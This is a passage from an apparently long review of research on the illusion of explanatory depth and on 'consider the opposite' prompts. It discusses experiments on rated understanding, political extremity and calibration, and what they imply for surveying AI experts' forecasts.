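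If the same difference holds for AI, an expert is more likely to overrate her understanding of a mechanism, such as how an AI agent finds a flaw in a program it has never seen, than her recall of a fact, such as last month's best score on Cybench. People who ask an expert instead of looking up a number usually hope to draw on her understanding of mechanisms.

### Confusing use with mechanism

People may overrate their understanding because they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Someone who can use a television remote may feel that she understands how it works, even if she can't say what happens inside it. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this without asking for explanations. They asked 329 students to rate their understanding of how each of 41 devices works. Half of the students saw pictures of whole devices,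 and the other half saw the same devices with their parts exposed, such as a car with its hood open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 with the parts shown. Ratings were lower with the parts shown for every device except a spray bottle, for which they were almost the same.

The pictures could have lowered ratings simply because students saw parts they didn't recognise and sensibly concluded that they understood the device less well than they had thought. So the second experiment, with 381 students, showed no pictures. Before each rating, some students judged whether a statement about how something works was true, for example that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others judged a statement about what something, such as an alarm clock, is for, and a control group judged none. No statement concerned any of the 41 devices.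 Ratings averaged 4.84 after statements about mechanisms, 5.10 after statements about uses, and 5.11 in the control group.

That difference of about a quarter of a point is statistically significant, but it is less than a quarter of the difference in the first experiment. Much of the effect of the pictures may therefore have come from the unfamiliar parts. Zemla and Corral also acknowledge that the statements about mechanisms were harder, and that struggling with hard questions could make people more modest about their knowledge of anything. They suggest giving people difficult mathematics problems instead, to see whether their ratings of how well they understand devices fall just as much.

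Ratings were similar after statements about uses and in the control group, which fits the idea that people think about use by default. But confusing use with mechanism can't fully explain the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it for natural phenomena, such as earthquakes, that people don't operate. The illusion seemed somewhat weaker for natural phenomena than for devices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the confusion plays only a small part.

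Many experts use AI systems every day, so they could well confuse knowing how to use these systems with knowing how they work. An engineer who knows which tasks to give a coding agent and how to phrase them might give a high rating when asked, "How well do you understand how coding agents work?" That knowledge is useful, but it differs from knowing how training and tools make the agent succeed or fail.

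### Thinking in the abstract

In *Missing the Trees for the Forest* (2010), Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla proposed that people overrate their understanding of a thing when they think about it abstractly. Someone who thinks of a pen as a thing that writes has no reason to notice that she doesn't know what keeps the ink from leaking out. Zemla and Corral report that some people in the 2010 experiments rated how well they understood "how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work" instead of how a ballpoint pen works. They gave lower first ratings, and their ratings changed less after they tried to explain. This is useful for survey writers because a few extra words had part of the effect of asking for a written explanation. The result does little to decide between the two accounts, because the longer wording both makes people think concretely and rules out an answer about use.

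In another of the 2010 experiments, before rating anything, participants explained either why or how they do things like drive a car, get dressed and back up a computer. Explaining why was meant to make them think abstractly, and explaining how was meant to make them think concretely. The exercise changed the size of the illusion but not the first ratings, so the difference must have arisen in the second ratings. This is awkward for the theory, since abstract thinking is supposed to hide gaps at the time of the first rating. Zemla and Corral suggest that first ratings didn't move because describing how to drive a car means describing a procedure rather than a mechanism, and because participants had already learned from the training example what kind of understanding to rate.

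### Social expectation and mental load

People may also claim to understand what they think they ought to understand. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor found a larger illusion for topics that are more socially desirable to know about. In 2024 they tested this again, along with whether social expectation has a stronger effect when people have no chance to think. Half of the students had four seconds to rate each event while remembering a pattern of four coloured boxes and two nonsense syllables. The other half had unlimited time and remembered an easy pattern of three boxes. Each student then explained an event that an earlier sample had judged either more or less desirable to know about.

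None of the predicted effects reached significance. The illusion was about as large for the desirable events as for the others, and load did not detectably change the effect of desirability. The illusion was 0.35 points larger under heavy load, with an uncertainty range of roughly zero to 0.7 points. The experiment gives no good evidence for an effect of mental load, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable one. It was also a weak test of social expectation, because the two sets of events differed by only half a point on a seven-point scale of desirability, much less than in the earlier work.

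In exploratory analyses, Gaviria and Corredor found that students who did better on the memory tasks had a smaller illusion, in both the easy and the hard condition. The illusion was also smaller among students who had taken university courses in Colombian history and among those who scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive wrong answers. Zemla and Corral used one problem of this kind, in which soup and crackers cost $4.50 together and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people answer that the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25. These are correlations, and the memory result could reflect either who the students were or how much the task taxed them. Training does not always reduce the illusion, since Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding that graduates overrate their ability to explain topics in their own field.

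Social influence could also work through what other people know. Wilson describes a study in which people read about invented phenomena and claimed to understand them better when told that scientists understood them and had made the knowledge accessible. Easy access to information may have a similar effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this to AI and predicts that the illusion will grow as people get answers from AI systems with less effort. By the same logic, people should overrate their understanding least when they know that nobody has a full explanation, as with much of what happens inside large AI models.

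Wilson also discusses a purely statistical explanation, regression to the mean. If a first rating is extreme partly by chance, the second will tend to be closer to the average. This can explain why someone who rated her understanding of zippers a 7 later rates it a 5. But regression should also raise ratings that were low by chance, so it can't by itself explain a fall in the average of all ratings unless the experimenter picked items with unusually high first ratings.

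### Explaining one thing lowers ratings of others

All these accounts try to explain why the first rating is too high. The second rating seemed to need less explanation, because it seems obvious that failing to explain a zipper reveals gaps in one's knowledge of zippers. Meyers and colleagues call this assumption the "specificity principle". They tested it by asking people to rate six things, explain one of them, and then rate all six again.

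The first experiment used only mechanical devices. The second repeated it with a control group that typed a description of a bedroom instead of an explanation. Before both ratings, all participants also received instructions to judge how well they could describe each causal step from start to finish. The third experiment used two devices, two natural phenomena and two questions about economics, such as how trade with China affects the average American.

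| Experiment | What people rated | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | The item they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The five other items | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 (156 people explained) | The item they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The five other items | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 (172 people copied text) | All six items | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
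| 3 (119 people explained) | The item they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | The five other items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 (145 people copied text) | All six items | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

After trying to explain how a zipper works, people thought they knew less about how snow forms than they had before. Writing about a zipper can't reveal a specific gap in someone's knowledge of snow, so finding such gaps can't explain the whole drop, and a more general change must also be involved. Trying to explain one thing may remind people that they can explain less than they assumed, and they may apply that lesson to everything on the list. This inference is not unreasonable, since a person who overrated herself on one item out of six has probably overrated herself on some of the others.

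Ratings also fell in the control groups. In the second experiment, people who had only copied text lowered their ratings about half as much as people who had explained something. Asking for a rating twice is apparently enough to produce part of the drop, perhaps because people think harder the second time or assume that the researcher expects a different answer. In the third experiment, ratings fell by 0.21 points for the explained item and by 0.15 in the control group, a difference of only 0.06 points. Experiments without such a control group, like Gaviria and Corredor's, probably overstate the effect of explaining.

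Meyers and colleagues warn that the larger drops for unexplained items don't show that explaining something else works better, because ratings of some items fell more when people explained them and ratings of others fell more when people explained something different. In one experiment in Roeder's dissertation, *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate*, ratings of unexplained items fell less than those of explained ones. Wilson criticises Meyers and colleagues for having people re-rate all six items on one page, which may encourage people to compare them. In Wilson's experiment, people explained six devices and rated twelve, and ratings of the unexplained devices again fell further. In a second experiment, some of the reduction remained a week later, even for devices that people had not seen before.

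Specific gaps may still contribute to the drop in ratings. Wilson cites earlier work in which the number of causal links in an explanation and its apparent completeness predicted how far the rating of the explained item fell. But explanation quality had no detectable effect on how far the drop spread to unexplained devices, which suggests the spread comes from the experience of trying to explain rather than from what people discover while doing it.

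If a survey begins with a mechanism prompt, which asks experts to explain step by step how something produces its effect, the prompt could affect their answers to every later question about understanding. Suppose a researcher knows a lot about computing costs but little about how models learn to write exploits. After struggling to explain the exploits, she may lower her ratings of how well she understands both topics, although only her rating for exploits was too high. Her ratings would be lower on average, but they wouldn't distinguish any better between what she understands and what she doesn't.

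### Understanding an AI model from single predictions

Few of these experiments involve anything like an AI system. An exception is *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* by Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), which studied non-technical people trying to understand an AI model from explanations of its individual predictions. The explanations came from SHAP, a method that divides the gap between a prediction and the model's average prediction into contributions from each input. For a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, SHAP might show that one applicant's high income raised the estimate and their short credit history lowered it.

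Forty people took part in moderated sessions, and another 107 took part online as crowd workers. They used a spreadsheet-like display and had to work out the model's general behavior from individual cases. They felt they understood the model, but this feeling weakened once the researchers examined their understanding.

This could happen because the numbers in each SHAP explanation add up, so nothing seems to be missing. But income may matter a lot for applicants with debts and hardly at all for others, and a few cases may not reveal this. Similarly, someone who has read a few transcripts of an AI agent at work may mistake knowing how it solved those tasks for knowing how it solves tasks in general. However, the participants in this study were not AI experts, and a model whose inputs fit into a spreadsheet is far simpler than the systems that experts make forecasts about.

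### What the ratings measure

The outcome in all these experiments is people's rating of their own understanding. The instructions in Meyers and colleagues' second and third experiments define understanding as how well someone could describe every step of a process and say how each step causes the next. A rating is therefore a person's guess about her own ability to explain. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding. A drop from 4 to 3 shows that someone's sense of understanding has changed, but only a separate test of her knowledge could show that 3 is more accurate.

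The drop does not measure the accuracy of a forecast, which can be judged only against the outcome. A person can forecast well without understanding the mechanism. For example, a forecaster who extends the trend in METR's time horizons may come close to the next value without knowing how the models complete longer tasks. Even an engineer who can explain a model's training in detail may be wrong about what the next one will do.

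## Explaining a mechanism compared with listing reasons

If trying to explain something lowers people's rating of how well they understand it, it might also make them less sure of opinions that depend on that understanding. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this with opinions about government policies in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. People's positions became more moderate after they explained how a policy works, but not after they listed reasons for their position. Later experiments confirmed the drop in rated understanding, but most found little or no change in opinions. None of these researchers reports scoring forecasts after either prompt, so their results are only indirect evidence about calibration.

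### One question, two prompts

Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a certain AI agent can break into a test copy of a company's web server within a day and without human help. Someone who wants to probe this estimate could use either of two prompts:

- **Mechanism prompt:** Explain step by step how the agent would complete this task, and how each step leads to the next.
- **Reasons prompt:** List your reasons for thinking that the agent can complete this task, starting with the most important.

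The mechanism prompt and the reasons prompt are both modelled on the policy experiments. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021), a master's thesis that repeated one of these experiments in Turkey, gives the full instructions. The mechanism prompt asks for an unbroken causal chain from the first step to the last. The reasons prompt asks for every reason behind a position, but the reasons don't have to be connected.

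The expert might answer the mechanism prompt by writing that the agent lists the server's pages, tries unusual inputs, notices an error message that points to a flaw, and writes code to exploit it. She may then get stuck on how the agent tells a real flaw from a harmless error, or what it does after its fortieth failed attempt. She might answer the reasons prompt by writing that the agent solved most of the tasks in a hacking competition, that each new model has done better than the last, and that a colleague watched the agent break into a similar server. She could write this without noticing that she doesn't know how the agent recovers from failure.

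A step-by-step answer can also miss the mechanism. The steps above describe a procedure anyone could use to break into a server, and Rozenblit and Keil found no illusion of understanding for procedures. A security specialist could get every step right and feel as confident as before without explaining why the agent would choose those steps. So a mechanism prompt about an AI system should cover both the steps and what makes the system take each one.

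### The experiments of 2013

In their first experiment, Fernbach and colleagues asked 198 Americans to rate their understanding of six policies from 1 to 7. The policies included a national flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and sanctions on Iran. Each person then explained two of the policies and rated their understanding of them again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

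Participants also rated their position on each policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favor). Extremity was measured as the distance from the midpoint of 4, so it could range from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. They may have felt obliged to moderate their answer after a poor explanation, so another 111 people gave their position only after explaining. Their average was 1.19, also below 1.41. This second group had no earlier answer to change, but they may still have felt awkward claiming a strong view right after explaining the policy badly.

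The second experiment compared 47 people who explained mechanisms with 65 who listed reasons. People's ratings of their own understanding fell more after explaining mechanisms than after listing reasons. The small drop in the reasons group came from people who couldn't give any reason. Positions became less extreme after people explained mechanisms, but were equally extreme before and after they listed reasons. The evidence for this difference in extremity is weak. Fernbach and colleagues report it as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic, F(1, 110) = 3.90, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.051.

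In the third experiment, 92 people either explained how a policy works or listed reasons for their position, and then received a bonus of 20 cents. They could keep it, turn it down, or donate it to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people who started with the strongest positions, those who listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who explained the mechanism. Among people who started near the middle, there was no clear difference. Whether people donate is better evidence of a change of mind than another rating, though 20 cents is a small amount.

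The measure most relevant to experts' confidence is how certain people were of their positions, but the evidence on it is thin. Only participants in the first experiment rated their certainty, and they did so only after explaining. People who lowered their ratings of their own understanding more were less certain (a correlation of 0.31), and less certain people held more moderate positions (a correlation of 0.75). This is what we'd expect if explaining makes people less certain, but nobody rated their certainty beforehand, so we can't tell whether it fell. People who had been unsure all along might have been more willing to lower their ratings of their understanding, and might also have held more moderate views.

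### Attempts to repeat the result

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and then 405 people, and the third once, with 343. These preregistered studies had samples roughly three to four times as large as the originals, which gave them a much better chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their positions were no less extreme, and they favored their own political side as much as before.

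Crawford and Ruscio confirmed an older finding that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it. Fernbach and colleagues had seen this only among people who justified their view of a policy by evaluating it, for example by saying it was a bad idea. Asking experts for reasons could therefore make them more confident.

Yılmaz ran two experiments, with 241 and 250 people. He expected the mechanism prompt to have the larger effect on issues that people don't see as moral, such as daylight saving time, but neither experiment supported this. In the first, rated understanding of these issues fell by 0.49 points after people explained the mechanism and by 0.26 after they listed reasons. Extremity fell by 0.10 after explaining and rose by 0.01 after listing reasons.

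In Yılmaz's first experiment, 40 of the 102 people asked to explain a mechanism wrote nothing that the researchers could count as a mechanistic explanation. Leaving these people out could bias the comparison with people who listed reasons, because those who did explain a mechanism also scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive wrong answers (2.5 out of 3, against 1.92).

In *I know that I know nothing* (Voelkel et al., 2018), 41% of the people assigned to explain mechanisms dropped out, compared with 25% of those assigned to list reasons. Among the 492 who finished, rated understanding fell by 0.24 points after explaining and rose by 0.07 after listing reasons, which is not a significant change. The study tested whether explaining policies makes people less prejudiced against groups with different political views, and found no such effect. Dropout on this scale would be a serious problem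 for a small panel of AI experts, because those who stayed might be the ones who know most about how the systems work or who have more time.

One replication, *The moderation effect of Illusion of Explanatory Depth of Knowledge* (Ebrahimi, Hemmatian and Purmohammad, 2022), did find that both rated understanding and extremity fell after explanation, in an online sample of 100 Iranians. Both fell more for national issues than for international ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that people think about national issues more concretely. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla's finding that concrete thinking reduces the illusion.

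FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Crawford and Ruscio's paper and a 2023 paper by Walker and colleagues as failed replications. The atlas omits Ebrahimi and colleagues' successful replication and Yılmaz's two failed ones, but failures would still outnumber successes if it included them.

### Does the type of issue matter?

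Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach, two of the researchers behind the 2013 experiments, suggest in their book *The Knowledge Illusion* that the effect depends on why people hold a position. Someone who supports carbon trading because she expects it to cut emissions has reason to doubt her position if she can't explain how it would, but someone who opposes assisted suicide because she considers it murder doesn't need to know how a law on it would work. According to Yılmaz, the book describes an experiment in which explaining didn't change people's positions on abortion and assisted suicide. In later experiments, as predicted, explaining reduced both rated understanding and extremity for issues that people judge by consequences, but not for issues that involve values they refuse to trade off.

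Other results don't fit the account. Sloman told Yılmaz about three experiments, only one of which showed the predicted pattern. In another, rated understanding fell for issues of value but not for issues of consequence. In the third, people's positions on issues of consequence became more extreme. The account also does little to explain the failed replications. Crawford and Ruscio closely followed the 2013 experiments, which mostly used policies that people judge by their consequences. Yılmaz found no advantage for the mechanism prompt even on the issues that people didn't see as moral.

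If Sloman and Fernbach are right, estimates of AI capabilities should respond to a mechanism prompt, because they concern questions of fact, such as whether an agent can break into a server. Estimates of risk may depend on more than facts. An expert's probability of a catastrophe could partly express her attitude to AI companies, and failing to explain how the catastrophe would unfold might not change that attitude.

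### Does explaining make people more open to others?

Even if explaining a mechanism doesn't make people less certain, it could make them more willing to learn from someone who knows more. This might help a forecaster more than becoming less certain would, because new information can raise an estimate that is too low and doubt alone can't.

*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments. Participants rated their agreement with an economic claim from 1 to 5, for example that trade with China makes most Americans better off. They then saw how economists or members of the public had supposedly answered, and rated the claim again. The answers were the same whichever group they were attributed to. In the first experiment, participants weren't asked to explain anything, and they moved no further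 towards the economists than towards the public. In the second, participants first explained how trade with China affects the American economy, and then moved by 0.33 points towards the economists and by 0.11 towards the public.

The third and fourth experiments gave similar results, but none of the three included people who wrote something without explaining or justifying anything. The fifth added a group who copied out a text. People who explained moved 0.32 points towards the economists, and people who copied moved 0.28, so explaining made no detectable difference. Meyers and colleagues then combined all five experiments, with 2,862 people, and found that explaining did make people favor the economists' view. This comparison is weaker than it looks because part of the control group came from the first experiment, so, unlike in the fifth experiment, people were not randomly assigned to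 explain something or not.

The same experiments also measured extremity before and after the writing task, this time as the distance from the midpoint of the five-point scale:

| Experiment | What people wrote | Extremity before | Extremity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | How trade with China affects the economy | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 3 | How such trade works, or how recycling works | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 4 | How an economic issue works, why they held their view on it, or how a helicopter takes off | 0.84 | 0.80 |
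| 5 | How an economic issue works, or a copied text | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The drops in the third and fourth experiments were significant, but the one in the second was not. Neither significant drop depended detectably on what people wrote. Explaining how a helicopter works, or giving reasons, moderated people's views on economics about as much as explaining the economic issue did. So the drops, if real, probably don't come from people discovering gaps in their knowledge of economics.

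The fourth experiment also showed that the two prompts can be hard to keep apart. Two coders who didn't know the hypotheses sorted the written answers. By one coder's count, 48% of the people asked how an issue works described how it works, and 38% gave reasons for their view. Of those asked why they held their view, 43% described how the issue works and 42% gave reasons for their view. Meyers and colleagues point out that it is hard to say why you believe ships float without saying how they float. An AI expert may have the same difficulty, because her best reason for thinking that an agent can find software flaws may be an account of how it finds them.

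Humiston (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, expected people who had first tried to explain a policy to respond more to a persuasive argument about it, but they responded less. This result is not directly comparable with that of Meyers and colleagues, who showed people only a count of opinions, not an argument. Still, a survey organiser who asks experts to explain a mechanism and then shows them new evidence can't assume that explaining it will make them take the evidence more seriously.

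### Why reasons are easy to give

Fernbach and colleagues suggest that listing reasons leaves people's views unchanged because reasons can rest on values, hearsay and general principles, none of which requires much knowledge. An AI expert can write "larger models have always been better" or "people at the leading companies expect it" without knowing anything about the task in question. Such reasons come to mind so easily that writing them down doesn't test what she knows. She is also asked only for reasons that support her view, so even if she answers diligently, she has no occasion to look for reasons against it.

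However, a reason that is easy to give may still be good evidence. The expert who mentioned competition results and steady improvement across models was citing a track record, which may predict the agent's success better than her account of how it works. Hearsay can also be informative if it comes from someone who has run the test.

Mechanism prompts also carry a particular risk when the subject is AI. AI models do many things that nobody can explain in detail, so an expert's failure to explain how a model would complete a task is a much weaker reason for doubt than an engineer's failure to explain how a bridge would stand up. The expert may still lower her probability because of it. Experts have more often underestimated AI's benchmark results than overestimated them, so on benchmark questions this would probably make her estimate worse. None of the policy experiments could reveal this problem,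 because a position on a flat tax can't be checked against an outcome.

### Less confident is not the same as better calibrated

Suppose that an expert makes many claims about what AI systems can do, and that 70% of them prove true. If she states the same probability *f* for each claim, her expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − *f*)² + 0.3 × *f*² = 0.21 + (*f* − 0.7)².

The last term is her calibration error, and the 0.21 stays the same whatever probability she states:

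| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.30 |

A prompt that lowers her confidence from 90% to 70% improves her score. Lowering it to 50% doesn't help, because that replaces 20 points of overconfidence with 20 points of underconfidence. Lowering it to 40% makes her score worse than it was at 90%.

An expert who lowers her estimates from 90% to 50% can do harm that the score doesn't show. If her record shows that her "90%" usually means 70%, readers can correct for it. But if she now says 50% both for claims that are 70% likely and for toss-ups, readers can't tell which is which.

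The effects in the policy experiments were much smaller than this. As a crude conversion, suppose the 0-to-3 extremity scale measures a probability's distance from 50%, so that 3 points equal 50 percentage points. The drops of 0.13 and 0.22 in Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment would then be about 2 and 4 percentage points. An expert at 90% would drop to 88% or 86%, and her expected Brier score would improve from 0.25 to about 0.24. So even if the original result were reliable, a mechanism prompt probably wouldn't make experts far too cautious, but it would also correct little of their overconfidence.

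People in a group need different corrections. Suppose two experts both say 90%, but one's claims prove true 90% of the time and the other's 70%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25, an average of 0.17. If a prompt lowers both estimates to 70%, the scores become 0.13 and 0.21, and the average stays at 0.17. If only the overconfident expert came down to 70%, the average would improve to 0.15. A useful prompt therefore has to lower confidence mainly where it is too high. The experiments on explanation give little reason to expect that asking for explanations would do this, since explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things.

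To find out whether either prompt helps, someone would have to randomly assign AI experts to explain a mechanism, list reasons or do an unrelated writing task, and then ask all of them for probabilities on questions that resolve within months. A prompt is useful if it improves the experts' calibration without weakening their discrimination. Comparing the groups' average confidence would show only whether the prompts make experts more cautious.

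## Asking for reasons against one's own estimate

A counter-reasons prompt asks people why their own answer may be wrong. Psychologists have tried it on questions with known answers, so they could measure its effect on calibration, which nobody did in the policy experiments. In the best-known study, it improved calibration, but only modestly when people wrote one reason. Asking for many reasons can leave people more confident than before. Describing in detail how something could happen can also make it seem more likely than it is.

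### The experiments of 1980

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they rely mainly on evidence for the answer they have chosen. They asked students general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Students chose an answer and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right.

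In the first experiment each student answered ten questions this way. On ten more, they first wrote down all the reasons they could find for and against each of the two answers, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. This took about three minutes per question. The results for 68 students were:

| Measure | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
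| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the difference) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Discrimination | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Calibration error fell by about three quarters, roughly as much as in a training programme of 11 sessions with 200 questions each. But only 2.3 points of the drop in overconfidence came from students becoming less confident. The other 4 points came from better answers, and neither that gain nor the gain in discrimination was statistically significant. The students also answered all the ordinary questions first, so practice could have helped them.

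The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. Another 200 students answered 30 ordinary questions. On the next 30, they chose an answer, wrote down their reasons, and then gave a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting their answer, another wrote the best reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each.

| Reasons written | People | Overconfidence, ordinary questions | Overconfidence, with reasons | Calibration error, ordinary questions | Calibration error, with reasons |
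|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 66 | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 55 | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Both | 68 | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The improvement in calibration was statistically significant only among people who wrote contradicting reasons. Practice is unlikely to explain it, because calibration didn't steadily improve within either block of 30 questions. Koriat and colleagues conclude that people already think of supporting reasons, so writing one down adds nothing. Fernbach and colleagues similarly found that listing reasons for a position didn't change how extreme it was.

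The evidence that contradicting reasons caused the improvement is weaker than the usual summary of this study suggests. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote only contradicting reasons and in the group that wrote both supporting and contradicting reasons. Only one of these changes was statistically significant, but the researchers compared each group only with its own ordinary answers, not with the other group. Overconfidence fell by 2.2 points among those who wrote only contradicting reasons, and that drop was not significant.

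However, another group of 44 students wrote one reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when students wrote both kinds of reason, the contradicting one often just qualified the supporting one. An AI expert might do the same by writing "the agent solved most of the competition tasks" and then "though competition tasks are not quite like real servers". Asking only for a reason against her estimate at least makes her look for a separate one.

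People find it hard to give reasons against their own estimates. Eleven students in the contradicting group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The table leaves them out, but the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included. Anyone using this prompt in a survey should therefore read the answers, since an expert may give reasons for her estimate instead of against it.

### Better judgement or a hint to go lower?

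People asked "Why might you be wrong?" might infer only that the researcher thinks they are too confident. They might then lower their confidence in every answer by a few points without getting any better at telling which answers are doubtful. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) write in *Categorical Confidence* that the few methods known to reduce overconfidence seem to be directive, and may not have given people a better feeling for how much they know.

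The reasons students wrote in the first 1980 experiment offer some support for this view. Students were more confident when their first reason for the chosen answer was strong (a correlation of 0.66), but their confidence was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against that answer (correlations of 0.00 and −0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to think of contradicting reasons lowered confidence in general, while people still used the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. An expert who found a fatal objection to one forecast and a trivial objection to another might then lower their confidence in both by the same amount.

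Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence* (1983), the final report of a research programme that included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, argues against the hint explanation. In earlier studies, telling people that others like them were overconfident, or that they could answer 50% to everything if they were guessing, had not changed their answers much. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein then tried a prompt without a hint. People who saw a possible answer next to an alternative were less overconfident and better calibrated than people who judged the same answer alone. But in another condition of the study, people gave reasons for and against their answers and did no better.

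A survey can easily name an alternative in its questions. For example, it can ask whether OpenAI or another company will have the best score on a benchmark in December, instead of asking how likely OpenAI is to have the best score. This wording reminds an expert who has been thinking only about OpenAI that Anthropic and Google will also release models.

People can easily lower their stated confidence without becoming well calibrated. According to Perceptronics, eight researchers who studied confidence for a living were underconfident when they answered 500 general-knowledge questions, while untrained people were overconfident. The researchers knew that people are usually overconfident and had apparently corrected for it, but their confidence still varied too little with the difficulty of each question.

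A more selective prompt would ask what the expert doesn't know. *Known Unknowns* (2015) acknowledges that considering the alternative improves calibration, but proposes that people are often overconfident because they neglect missing evidence, rather than because they weigh the evidence they have unfairly. In its experiments, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative did, and it lowered confidence mainly on topics where people had been too confident. For the agent tasked with breaking into a server, the unknowns might be how many attempts it gets and whether the server's software is up to date. The experiments used trivia questions, so the result is only a promising lead for AI surveys.

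### Forecasts, and considering the opposite

Unlike general-knowledge questions, forecasts concern events that haven't happened yet. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982), in *Subjective confidence in forecasts*, tested whether this difference affects calibration. In three experiments, people predicted events of the following month, such as elections and sports results, and said how confident they were. According to Perceptronics, their confidence matched their accuracy about as closely as it did on equally hard questions about the past. A few more people than usual never claimed to be 100% sure, and those people were slightly less overconfident than the rest. Since people are overconfident in both forecasts and trivia answers, it is plausible that asking for reasons against their own estimates helps with both, but the comparison between past and future events doesn't test this.

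Hoch (1985) came closer to such a test by asking business students near graduation to predict how their job searches would go. Thinking of reasons an outcome might not happen made their predictions more accurate, while thinking of reasons it would happen made no difference. This matches the 1980 result, but with real forecasts. However, the students were predicting their own lives and probably wanted good news more than an expert predicting a benchmark would.

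Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave the technique its usual name, "consider the opposite". They showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People normally find more fault with the study they dislike. Telling them to be fair and objective didn't change this, but the bias disappeared when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result. An AI expert can apply this test to a new benchmark result by asking whether she would have complained about the small number of problems if the score had been low.

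The alternative need not be the exact opposite. People who explain how an outcome could come about then think it more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that explaining a different outcome as well reduced this effect, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, but only if it was plausible.

The choice of alternative matters more for numerical estimates than these experiments suggest, because an estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose an expert expects a score of 62% on Cybench. If she reads "why might you be wrong?" as "why might AI disappoint?", she may think of errors in the tests and slow releases, and lower her estimate to 55%, further from the actual score of 82%. Asking for one reason why the score could be much higher and one why it could be much lower avoids suggesting a direction. It might also remind her of the recent acceleration that many forecasters underrated.

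A similar ambiguity affects low probabilities. An expert who gives a 20% chance that a company will raise its risk rating is 80% sure that it won't, so the reasons against her estimate are reasons to think it will. A prompt that asks for reasons against an estimate should make this clear, or some experts will argue that even 20% is too high.

### How many reasons to ask for

If one counter-reason helps, ten should help more, but Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), found the opposite. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that one would have expected it. Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most were told who had won, and some of these had to list either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. All then judged how likely one side had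 been to win. The table shows the average probability for the outcome that students had been told about; in the first experiment they rated the other side's chances, so the figures are what remains:

| Group | Experiment 1 (56 students) | Experiment 2 (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 45% | 48% |
| Told, listed nothing | not included | 58% |
| Told, asked for 2 thoughts | 55% | 54% |
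| Told, asked for 10 thoughts | 76% | 68% |

In the second experiment, students who tried to list ten ways the war could have gone differently were more convinced of the actual outcome than students who listed none. Those asked for ten managed fewer than nine on average, and rated the task much harder than students asked for two did. Sanna and colleagues explain that people infer from this difficulty that there were few ways for the Gurkhas to win.

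*Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation with experiments on a football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing 12 thoughts about other outcomes again increased the bias, but the effect tended to reverse among people who attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. The same mechanism applies to thoughts about the actual outcome. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who listed many such thoughts judged that outcome less likely.

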